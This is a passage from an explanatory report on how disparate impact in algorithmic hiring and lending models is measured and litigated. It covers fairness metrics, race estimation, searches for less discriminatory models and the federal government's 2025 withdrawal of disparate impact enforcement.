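Courts have used several significance tests, including the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test. Raghavan and Kim report that courts usually call a gap significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10%, 5% or 1% of the time. In 1977 the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. A gap of 3.2 standard deviations exceeds that threshold.

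In small samples, both the ratio and the significance test are unreliable. The agencies gave the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies said they would not infer adverse impact from such numbers without other evidence.

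When there are few applicants, chance alone can make a fair procedure fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose the employer in the worked example had only 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and chose about 26 of them by lottery. The lottery would fail the rule against one group or the other about half the time. With 1,000 applicants, it would fail about 4% of the time. A significance test protects against these false alarms but misses real disparities in small samples. If a model's true selection rates were 30% for group A and 21% for group B, a test on 100 applicants would detect the gap only about one time in six. The agencies relied mainly on the four-fifths rule for this reason. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule could produce large errors of both kinds, flagging fair procedures and passing unfair ones. The best remedy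 is more data, and the Uniform Guidelines allow investigators to combine results over a longer period.

In a very large sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With about 19,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly. A model that screens millions of people will almost always show some significant gap, so a significance test is little help in deciding whether the gap is worth a lawsuit. Raghavan and Kim also warn that a company hoping to pass such a test has a reason to run it on a small dataset.

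Courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the city had disciplined or turned away Black police officers and others after hair tests for cocaine. The pass rates of Black and white officers differed by about one percentage point, which the trial judge considered too small to be practically significant, according to JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected any requirement of practical significance and held that the officers had completed step one. According to Courthouse News, the court noted that a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers could fire 90 Black officers and no white ones without violating the four-fifths rule, because 82% of the Black officers would remain.

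Chien and colleagues write that courts generally require both statistical and practical significance, but the Boston decision shows that some do not. Raghavan and Kim's narrower description, that some courts also consider the size of the gap, fits the cases better. An employer assessing its legal risk should therefore calculate the ratio, the difference in percentage points and the statistical significance of the gap.

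### Scores and cutoffs

Many models produce a score, and the employer chooses a cutoff. Selection rates then depend on both the model and the cutoff. To compare the scores themselves, analysts use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If group A averages 60.0, group B averages 55.8 and the standard deviation within each group is 15 points, the standardized mean difference is 4.2/15, or 0.28.

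The next table shows the effect of this one difference at four cutoffs, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve. The third row matches the worked example.

| Share of group A above the cutoff | Share of group B above the cutoff | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 39% | 0.78 |
| 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.59 |

The same model passes the four-fifths rule when the employer interviews most applicants and fails it badly when the employer interviews only a few. A developer that tests its model at a low cutoff can therefore report a good ratio to a customer that will use a high cutoff. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer could also choose a cutoff that roughly equalizes selection rates even though the model's ranking still strongly favors one group. If a recruiter then reads the candidates in order of score, group B will still be at a disadvantage.

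The standardized mean difference does not depend on a cutoff, but it can miss a disparity that matters. Two groups can have the same average score while one has far fewer members near the top. An employer that interviews the top 5% would then interview far fewer people from that group, even though the standardized mean difference is zero.

### Who was qualified?

None of these measures accounts for whether the model chose well. As Raghavan and Kim observe, a model that picked people at random would pass every comparison of selection rates if the sample were large enough, but would be useless to an employer. Computer scientists have developed other measures that compare the model's decisions with the correct ones.

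Suppose the employer somehow knows which of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well. There are 240 qualified applicants in group A and 120 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 240 (40%) | 120 (30%) |
| Qualified applicants selected | 144 | 66 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 36 | 18 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 55% |
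| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 6.4% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 79% |

**Equal opportunity** requires a model to select the same share of qualified applicants from each group. The model selects 60% of them in one group and 55% in the other, so it comes close. The five-point gap is small enough to be due to chance (z ≈ 0.9).

**Equalized odds** requires equal opportunity and also requires the model to select the same share of unqualified applicants from each group. The model selects 10% of the unqualified applicants in group A and 6.4% of those in group B, so its mistakes in applicants' favor disproportionately benefit group A.

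**Calibration** requires that people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. If 70% of the group A applicants who score 70 are qualified, then 70% of the group B applicants who score 70 should be too. When a model gives only a yes or a no, the closest equivalent is to compare the share of selected applicants in each group who are qualified. Here that share is 80% in group A and 79% in group B. A full check would also compare the rejected applicants, of whom 23% in group A and 17% in group B are qualified.

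The model therefore clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but it comes close to equal opportunity and to equal reliability among the people it selects. Most of the gap in selection rates reflects the difference in qualification rates, which are 40% in one group and 30% in the other. Even a model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have an adverse impact ratio of 30/40, or 0.75.

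A perfect model could fail the rule and still be lawful if the employer justified it at step two. The employer could use the other figures as evidence that its scores predict performance equally well for both groups, but it would still have to show that its definition of "qualified" reflects the job. If Duke Power had defined qualified workers as those with a diploma, its diploma requirement would have looked perfect by all three measures.

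### Why the measures conflict

Two mathematical results from the mid-2010s show that the employer usually cannot improve the model enough for it to pass every test.

Alexandra Chouldechova's result, from *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), concerns yes-or-no decisions. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified and let *v* be the share of those selected from it who are qualified. Then in every group:

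share of unqualified selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of qualified selected

The equation just counts the same people in two ways. For group A, it gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 0.10, as in the table. Suppose the model is equally reliable for both groups (the same *v*) and selects the same share of qualified applicants from each. If *p* differs between the groups, the share of unqualified applicants selected must also differ, except in trivial cases, such as a model that never selects an unqualified person.

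The next table applies this to group B. Each row changes only which members of group B the model selects.

| Selected from group B | Adverse impact ratio | Share of qualified selected | Share of unqualified selected | Share of those selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 qualified, 18 unqualified (original) | 0.70 | 55% | 6.4% | 79% |
| 72 qualified, 18 unqualified | 0.75 | 60% | 6.4% | 80% |
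| 72 qualified, 28 unqualified | 0.83 | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| *Group A, for comparison* | | 60% | 10% | 80% |

Selecting six additional qualified applicants from group B achieves equal opportunity and makes selected applicants from both groups equally likely to be qualified, but the model still fails the four-fifths rule. If the model also selects ten additional unqualified applicants from group B, it achieves equalized odds and passes the rule. Selected applicants from group B are then less likely to be qualified than those from the other group, and a manager who noticed this might start to distrust candidates from group B.

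Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

A model can meet all three only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or if the model predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *x* be the average score of qualified people and *y* the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of qualified people, *p*, so:

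p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Every qualified person would then score 1 and every unqualified person would score 0, so the model would predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds.

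Reducing a disparity can also make a model more accurate. Moving from the first row of the table to the second does so and helps group B. These results apply to exact or nearly exact equality, which no court has ever required. They mean that a developer's claim to have a "fair" model is incomplete until the developer names the measure, because another measure may show a disparity in the same decisions.

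### What courts and regulators have counted

The law has mostly relied on selection rates, partly because an employer learns how well the people it hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Once a model is in use, nobody can fill in the rows of the table that depend on all the qualified applicants. Raghavan and Kim argue that a developer can measure more before the model goes into use, because its training data usually include outcomes for everyone in them. They propose that audits at that stage compare error rates and calibration across groups as well as selection rates.

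The recorded outcomes can be wrong, however. Suppose group B has 160 qualified applicants, but biased managers recorded 40 of them as unqualified. If the model selects only 4 of those 40, it selects 70 of the 160 overall, or 44%, far below the 60% for group A. An auditor who trusted the managers' records would calculate 55% and see only a small gap. Selection rates do not depend on those records, so the adverse impact ratio would still be 0.70. An auditor should therefore calculate selection rates even when outcome data are available.

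The 15 enforcement actions that Chien and colleagues collected relied on more methods than the four-fifths rule. When New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, it used regression analysis to estimate the gap that remained between men and women with similar finances, and found no unlawful discrimination. The result of such an analysis depends heavily on which factors are held constant. In the worked example, comparing only qualified applicants shrinks the gap from nine points to five. If the employer had no good reason to use a factor, holding it constant would hide part of the disparity the plaintiffs are challenging.

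The Justice Department used a different measure in its housing case against Meta because advertisements have no applicants to count. Under the settlement, Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with the people who saw it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, and to reduce the difference.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

All of these calculations require the auditor to know each person's group. The Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024) call for records by sex and by race or ethnicity. If an employer lacks these records and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the labor market, the agencies may infer an adverse impact. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending a separate requirement that large employers report the make-up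 of their workforces each year. Those reports cover employees, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates for applicants.

Outside employment, records of people's race are often missing. Federal law generally prevents lenders from considering applicants' race, and many lenders have no record of it. Allstate did not record the race of its policyholders, so when it settled a lawsuit over its insurance pricing in 2007, it could not identify the people entitled to notice of the settlement. Mortgages are an exception because lenders must report applicants' race to the government. Chien and colleagues describe a lawsuit against Navy Federal Credit Union in which the plaintiffs cited a regulator's research based on those public reports.

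When records don't include race, analysts often estimate it from names and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white. If a neighborhood contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, BISG gives a person with that surname who lives there an 80% probability of being Black. In a neighborhood with the opposite pattern, the probability is 20%.

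An analyst can assign each person to the most likely group or divide the person between groups by probability, for example by counting someone as 80% of one Black applicant and 20% of one white applicant. Either way, errors in the estimates affect the measured disparity. Suppose a method correctly labels 80% of group A and 85% of group B, and its mistakes are unrelated to whom the model selects. In the worked example, the 540 people labeled A would include 60 members of B, and the 460 people labeled B would include 120 members of A. The measured selection rates would be about 29.0% and 23.3%. The adverse impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to just above 0.80, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass it.

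Errors can also exaggerate a disparity. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so BISG relies heavily on neighborhood to tell them apart, and it is most likely to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. If those people are also more likely than other Black applicants to qualify for a loan, the group BISG labels Black will have an artificially low approval rate. Because the method's error rates vary with the population, an auditor cannot simply use an error rate from another study to correct the result. Meta's settlement provided for a version of BISG with added privacy protections. The method does not estimate sex, disability or religion.

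### Who counts as an applicant?

A selection rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. In 1979 the agencies defined an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job, and they excluded people who withdraw. An employer can therefore change its ratio without changing whom it selects. If 120 of the rejected applicants in group B had found the job advertisement off-putting and never applied, the selection rate for group B would have been 84 out of 280, or 30%. The disparity would have vanished, though the same 84 people got interviews. A recruiting drive that attracts many new applicants from group B could instead lower the group's selection rate and make a well-intentioned employer look worse. The Uniform Guidelines make allowances for both situations.

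Courts have argued over the right comparison group for decades. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), which concerned the hiring of Black teachers in a suburb of St. Louis, the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether to compare the district with the rest of its county or with the county and the city together. The choice mattered because Black teachers made up a much larger share of the city's teaching staff.

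Software has made it harder to define the pool of candidates used to measure disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim describe a tool that searches the profiles on a job platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool might be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with suitable qualifications. Each pool can give a different ratio between groups' selection rates, and the company that runs the audit usually gets to choose which pool to use.

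For the same reason, a developer cannot certify that a model is free of disparate impact everywhere. A model may select equal shares of two groups in New York and unequal shares in Atlanta because the applicants differ. To get a better result, a developer could also add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, which would raise the measured ratio without helping real applicants.

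### General-purpose language models

A company that builds a model to screen applicants for one job can describe the likely applicants and the decision, but the developer of a general-purpose language model usually cannot. One employer may ask the model to score résumés out of 100, another may ask for the five best candidates, and a third may ask for a summary that a manager will read before deciding. The developer does not know which groups the applicants belong to or how many the employer will interview. The model has no overall selection rate because selections happen only in particular uses of it.

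Karvonen and Marks found that a gap can appear or disappear depending on what the prompt contains. A developer could therefore test thousands of prompts and still miss a gap that appears with an employer's prompt.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the number of cases an auditor might test grows exponentially with the size of the input. An application form with 10 yes-or-no questions can be filled out in 1,024 ways, and one with 20 questions in about a million. A résumé or a video interview has too many variations to count, so an auditor has to test a sample and hope that it resembles the real applicants.

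If a model writes a paragraph about each candidate, an auditor cannot calculate selection rates until someone acts on those paragraphs. Raghavan and Kim consider comparisons of selection rates poorly suited to such systems. An auditor could have people rate the paragraphs and compare the average ratings, but the result would depend partly on the raters. It would be better to measure the decisions the manager makes after reading the paragraphs, since those decisions determine who gets the job, but this requires the employer's cooperation.

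These obstacles help explain why so much research on language models uses name-swap tests. Researchers write the files themselves, so they know which group each one signals and need no real applicants. Yu and colleagues' artificial résumés partly make up for what these tests miss by providing a pool with realistic differences between groups, though not the pool any particular employer will see.

The employer is in a better position than the developer to measure disparate impact. Once it has settled on a model, a prompt and a rule for whom to interview, it can count the results by group, as Duke Power could have done with its tests. It needs to know the applicants' groups and have enough applicants for the figures to be reliable. It also has to repeat the count whenever it rewrites the prompt or the developer replaces the model, because the earlier figures describe a selection procedure that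 is no longer in use.

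## How can a fairer model that works as well be found?

The employer's model in the worked example has an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. If the employer can justify the model, rejected applicants who sue will need to find a less discriminatory alternative. They would have to devise another kind of test if the employer had used a written one, but anyone with the data can look for an alternative to a trained model by training it again.

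### Many models, the same accuracy

The employer's model makes 204 mistakes about its 1,000 applicants. It rejects 150 qualified people and selects 54 unqualified ones. A second model could make the same number of mistakes about a partly different group of people.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 796 | 796 |
| Selected from group A | 180 of 600 (30.0%) | 172 of 600 (28.7%) |
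| Selected from group B | 84 of 400 (21.0%) | 92 of 400 (23.0%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The second model selects two fewer qualified and six fewer unqualified people from group A, and two more qualified and six more unqualified people from group B. It is as accurate as the first model and just passes the four-fifths rule. But it does worse on another measure, because 83% of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with only 74% of those from group B.

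Many models have nearly equal accuracy on the same task but differ in other respects, including their effects on groups. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) treats two models as equal if their performance on the same test data differs by no more than a margin suited to the task.

Some of the variation between models comes from chance. Training software often starts from random settings, takes the cases in random order and holds out a random share for testing, so each run produces a slightly different model. The rest comes from the developer's choices, such as which inputs to use, how to fill in missing answers and what the model should predict. Black and colleagues describe models trained on US tax data whose disparate impact fell when they predicted how much money an audit would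 bring in instead of whether there was fraud. The change required no new data.

A developer searches for an alternative by training many candidates and measuring each one's accuracy and selection rates on cases not used in its training. The developer then plots accuracy against disparity and drops any candidate that another one beats on both. The remaining candidates form a frontier, along which a smaller disparity always comes with lower accuracy.

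Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, ran such a search on three public datasets. They trained five types of model, with and without techniques that reduce disparity, and kept between 250 and 464 candidates per dataset. For Boston mortgage applications, they started from a model that was about as accurate as the best but was not on the frontier, and found another that was both fairer and more accurate. For the other two datasets, they started from the most accurate model, which was on the frontier, so every fairer candidate was less accurate. The researchers picked these starting points for illustration, so the results don't show how often a real company's model is off the frontier.

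Black and colleagues argue that a fairer model with equal accuracy almost always exists, but they do not claim the improvement will be large. When a model makes few mistakes, developers have little room to redistribute them. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) likewise say in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that developers can often build many equally accurate models and choose one with less disparate impact.

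Finding the fairest model is much harder. According to Cen and colleagues, Laufer and his coauthors showed that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. They also showed that a model that is fairer on one set of data may not be fairer on another. An exhaustive search is possible for some simple models. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either returns a fairer model or certifies that none exists.

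### Should companies have to search?

Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to search for a fairer model before it uses one with a disparate impact. At the second step of a disparate impact case, they argue, a company can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate model that did less harm. They add that developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy and can compare disparities at the same time for little extra cost. Plaintiffs usually lack the data, expertise and money to do the search themselves.

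Some older law supports a duty to search for alternatives with less racial impact. Shortly after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that an employer proves business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would do the job as well with less racial impact. The Uniform Guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating a test. But in 1975 the Supreme Court said it was for the plaintiff to show an alternative after the employer had justified its test, and Congress wrote that sequence into Title VII in 1991. The federal housing department also left the burden with plaintiffs in its 2013 rule, so that neither side would have to prove a negative. The duty to search is therefore easier to defend as a policy than as a reading of Title VII.

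For a time, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, took a similar view. In its fair lending report for 2023, it told lenders to develop a process for considering "a range of less discriminatory models," according to Oxford Law Blogs (2024).

Black and colleagues would require a company to have processes for collecting or estimating people's group membership, measuring the model's disparate impact before and during use, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. The company would also have to record why it ended the search. The larger the disparity, the more they would expect it to spend. They consider such a search lawful because no applicant's race affects the decision about that applicant, although others dispute this.

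Their main real-world example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different combinations of inputs and adjusting the model's settings, the monitor then found several alternatives with smaller disparities and similar performance. This took most of two years, even with the company's cooperation, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Upstart also rejected the monitor's approach, saying that the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy" of its models, and the two sides never agreed on what counted as equal performance.

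### The best of many models

Critics of a duty to search object that a company can always train one more model. To see how much extra models help in the worked example, suppose the employer retrains its model many times and keeps only the versions accurate enough to use. These versions' adverse impact ratios follow a bell curve with an average of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the original model's 0.70 was somewhat unlucky. About one version in 44 has a ratio above 0.80.

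| Models trained | Average ratio of the best one | Chance that at least one exceeds 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | nearly 100% |

Going from 10 models to 100 raises the best ratio by about 0.03. The next 900 models raise it by about 0.02.

Even these gains are overstated if the employer measures the ratios on a limited number of test applicants. A model can get a high ratio because it treats the groups more equally or because the test happened to include applicants who raised its ratio. The model with the highest ratio has probably benefited from both, so its ratio will probably be lower for new applicants.

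Suppose the models' true ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.02, and measurement error accounts for the rest of the spread. (Testing each model on a separate sample of about 14,000 applicants would produce an error of this size.) The share of a model's apparent advantage that is real is then, on average:

0.02² / 0.03² = 4/9

The best of 100 models appears to have a ratio of 0.82, which is 0.08 above the average. Only about 0.03 of that difference is real, so the model's ratio on new applicants will average 0.77, and it will probably fail the four-fifths rule that it seemed to pass. The best of 1,000 models appears to have a ratio of 0.84 but will average 0.78 on new applicants. Searching ten times as many models therefore raises the apparent ratio by 0.02 and the real ratio by only about 0.01.

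The employer can get a reliable figure by setting aside some cases before the search begins and testing only the chosen model on them. Black and colleagues recommend that developers check reductions in disparity on new data as rigorously as they check accuracy.

### When can a company stop?

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for ending the search. The company first decides what it costs to train another model and how much it values a reduction in the gap between selection rates. Dividing the cost by the value gives a threshold, the smallest expected reduction that would justify training another model. At any point in the search:

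expected reduction = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The company knows neither quantity, so the algorithm uses an upper limit for each. The improvement cannot be larger than the best gap found so far, because that would take the gap below zero. After *t* models (two or more), the upper limit on the chance of beating the best one is:

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

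Here δ is the risk of error that the company accepts, such as 0.05. The limit is 44% after 10 models, 7.4% after 100 and 1.0% after 1,000. After each model, the company multiplies the limit by the best gap so far and stops once the result falls below its threshold.

Suppose the employer in the example would stop when another model is likely to reduce the gap by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If group A's selection rate stays at 30% and we ignore measurement error, the algorithm stops after about 460 models. An employer that knew the true distribution of models could typically stop after about five. The algorithm needs more because its guarantee assumes almost nothing about the models. Small models are still cheap to train in these numbers. Hays and colleagues estimate that theirs cost about $0.00004 each, so 460 would cost about two cents.

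With at least 95% probability, the expected benefit of one more model is no greater than the threshold when the search stops. This guarantee holds even though the company checks the results after every model, which would undermine an ordinary significance test. A company could therefore show the result to a court as evidence that it searched enough.

However, the guarantee covers only more retraining by the same procedure. A company that left a useful input out of every candidate model could get a valid certificate for a poor search. Hays and colleagues present the method as one part of a broader inquiry. They suggest that when it shows more retraining is pointless, the company can put its effort into other parts of the model's design.

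The researchers tested the method on public data about income, employment and mortgages, comparing white people with everyone else. They drew samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each, about 4 million in total. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the fairest and least fair models of a given type, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. Those extremes exaggerate what one company could expect, because they come from 225,000 models trained on 45 samples. For most of the standard methods, the standard deviation of the gap was only one to two points. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. The algorithm generally trained tens of models more than necessary.

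The guarantee did not always hold in these tests. The algorithm almost never failed when the researchers gave it each model's true gap. But when it had to rely on measured gaps, as a company would, the true benefit of continuing exceeded the algorithm's limit at some point in up to 38% of searches with standard methods and up to 48% with methods designed to reduce disparity. The target failure rate was 5%. Failures were rare or absent in the mortgage data.

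The proof assumes that the amount by which the winning model's apparent performance exceeds its true performance does not shrink as the search goes on. The simulations often violated this assumption. Hays and colleagues attribute the violations to their use of a fixed pool of models and expect the assumption to hold in practice, which is plausible, but they have not tested it on a company's data. Lenders also train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records. With that much data, retrained models may differ less from one another, so there may be less to gain from a search.

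Employers cannot retrain a large language model hundreds of times, but they can write many versions of the prompt and compare their effects on groups. Hays and colleagues note that people could also use their algorithm to decide when to stop trying randomly chosen prompts.

### Searching without the company's model

Under Title VII, the applicants still have to prove that an alternative exists. Chien and colleagues note that the homeowners' complaint against State Farm raises the question of whether equally valid ways of processing claims would reduce the disparity. Plaintiffs would need training data, engineers and computing power to answer it by building a rival model, and companies often refuse to share data or models, claiming they are trade secrets.

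Cen and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether a fairer model exists without training one as large as the company's. They measure performance by a standard training loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalizes confident mistakes most. They measure disparity by the gap between the groups' average predicted scores. The plaintiffs would need test cases, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

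The plaintiffs train a set of small models with different penalties for disparity and plot the frontier. They then fit this equation to it:

lowest loss at a given gap = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + shape(gap)

*N* is the number of adjustable settings in the model and *D* is the number of training cases. Three more constants determine the shape of the curve. Finally, the plaintiffs replace *N* and *D* with the company's figures to predict the frontier for a model of that size. This works because, according to the equation, a larger model or more data moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape. The equation has seven constants in total, so seven small models could be enough in principle, though the researchers advise training more.

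Suppose the company's model has a gap of 9 percentage points, and the predicted frontier reaches the same loss at a gap of 5. The plaintiffs could argue that the company could have narrowed the gap by at least 4 points without making its predictions worse.

So far the evidence comes from artificial data. Cen and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each and tried 100 penalty settings with three runs of each, which is far more than seven models. They varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The predicted curves matched the results well but not perfectly. More than one set of constants fitted the same points, so two sets that give the same predictions for small models could give different predictions for a large one.

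The researchers call their method conservative because a real search never finds every good model, so the true frontier should be at least as good as the one the plaintiffs find. But extrapolating to a much larger model can introduce errors in either direction, and the method does not yet provide a margin of error. The researchers also suggest that plaintiffs might draw the curve below all the observed points. A defendant would surely object, because this would make the company's model look further from the frontier.

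A court might also want to see an actual model. According to Black and colleagues, courts have required evidence that a proposed alternative would reduce the disparity, and have rejected speculative ones. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. For now, plaintiffs could more realistically follow the paper's other suggestion and use the estimate to support a request for the company's model and data.

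### What counts as working as well?

Someone has to decide how much accuracy an alternative may lose, and the legal standards vary. The Justice Department now requires an equally effective alternative, as the majority in *Wards Cove* did before Congress intervened. Black and colleagues report that some lower courts have since asked for an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC suggested in 2023 that a "comparably effective" one could be enough. The housing department expressly declined to require equal effectiveness.

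Lenders have had to decide for themselves how to find a fairer model that works as well. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors and found that lenders' search methods vary widely. Gillis and colleagues describe three common cutoffs for accepting an alternative model. Some lenders accept one within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance. Some accept one within the current model's confidence interval, the range of values consistent with its test results. Others accept a less accurate alternative if it still outperforms an earlier version of their own model.

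In the worked example, suppose the best model found in the employer's search has a ratio of 0.77 on new applicants and an accuracy of 78.4%. The current model has a ratio of 0.70 and an accuracy of 79.6%, and the version before it had an accuracy of 77.0%. Whether an alternative exists then depends on the cutoff.

| Reading of "equally effective" | Accuracy an alternative needs | Does the new model qualify? |
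|---|---|---|
| No loss at all | 79.6% | No |
| Within one point | 78.6% | No |
| Within two points | 77.6% | Yes |
| Within the 95% confidence interval, 1,000 test cases | 77.1% | Yes |
| Within the 95% confidence interval, 10,000 test cases | 78.8% | No |
| Better than the previous version | above 77.0% | Yes |

The confidence interval is wider when there are fewer test cases, so more alternatives qualify, and the employer could disqualify this one by testing its current model on more people. Upstart's monitor used a similar interval, reasoning that the company had already accepted a model whose performance was uncertain within that range, so an alternative in the same range should also serve its purposes. That is a fair point about what the company would tolerate, but it does not prove that the alternative performs as well.

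Similar reasoning applies to a comparison with the previous version. An employer that accepted 77.0% a year ago will struggle to argue that 78.4% is unworkable. But the result depends on how good the old model was, and an employer using its first model has no earlier version to compare it with.

The strictest reading is the simplest to apply, but it gives the current model an unfair advantage. If the employer chose that model because it was the most accurate of many, some of its 79.6% accuracy was luck, as was some of the winning ratio. Its accuracy may fall to 79% on new applicants, but alternatives would have to match 79.6%. The employer should therefore compare the current model and the alternative on cases it did not use in choosing either one.

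A fixed cutoff also doesn't account for how much the disparity shrinks. Gillis and colleagues tested a different approach based on consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair practices whose harm outweighs their benefits. Their rules require the gap to shrink by a minimum amount for each point of accuracy lost, from one to four points depending on the rule. The employer's alternative loses 1.2 points of accuracy and narrows the gap from 9.0 points to 6.9, a reduction of 2.1. It would qualify under a one-for-one rule but not under a two-for-one rule.

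All these cutoffs depend on the employer measuring the right thing. Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to justify its definition of performance, because each extra requirement rules out more alternatives. They also warn that errors in the recorded outcomes, such as those made by biased managers, distort any measure of accuracy.

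## What has the federal government withdrawn, and what is still law?

Until 2025, a company whose model had a large disparate impact risked both a federal investigation and a private lawsuit. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump set out to remove the federal risk by signing Executive Order 14281. The order, published by the White House as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), makes it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." How much can be eliminated varies by field, because an agency can repeal its own regulations, but only Congress can repeal a statute, and only the courts can change how they interpret one.

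### What the order does

Trump told every agency to give low priority to enforcing the disparate impact parts of federal laws and rules. The order cites Title VII's employment provisions by section number. The Attorney General, the chair of the EEOC and the agencies responsible for housing, credit and consumer protection had 45 days to review their pending investigations and lawsuits. All agencies had 90 days to review permanent injunctions and consent judgments, which are settlements that a court enforces.

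The order is most specific about Title VI, the statute that covers recipients of federal funds. Trump revoked the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of the disparate impact parts of the Justice Department's Title VI regulations. He told the Attorney General to begin repealing similar regulations at every other agency, and to look for legal grounds to act against state laws that impose disparate impact liability.

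Trump's practical argument is that employers avoid useful tests for fear of lawsuits, so applicants miss jobs that would suit them. This can happen, because showing that a test predicts performance usually takes a study, and a small employer may drop a good test rather than pay for the study. But Trump's order misdescribes the law when it refers to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. A gap in outcomes only begins the three-step case, and plaintiffs lost most of the housing appeals that the Congressional Research Service reported.

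The order also calls for guidance on opening jobs to people without a college education. The president wants employers to do this voluntarily, though disparate impact law has been able to require it since *Griggs*.

The executive order binds only the executive branch. It must be implemented "consistent with applicable law," and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An employer whose hiring model has an unjustified disparate impact still violates Title VII, and the applicants it rejects can still sue. A later president could reverse the enforcement policy by signing a new order, although restoring repealed regulations would take longer.

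### Schools, hospitals and other recipients of federal funds

The Justice Department's Title VI regulations used to prohibit recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had the effect of discriminating by race, color or national origin. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted that provision in a rule that took effect on December 10, 2025. The rule also deleted provisions on affirmative action and some employment practices, and removed the words "or effect" from a provision about where recipients put their facilities. The remaining regulations cover only intentional discrimination.

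The department's legal argument starts from the Supreme Court's holding that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Congress authorized agencies to "effectuate" that prohibition, and the department argues that banning unintended effects goes far beyond that. Defenders of the old regulations can reply that intent is hard to prove, so a rule against unjustified effects helps enforce a ban on intentional discrimination. They can also note that the first Title VI regulations, issued in December 1964, months after Congress passed the law, already referred to effects.

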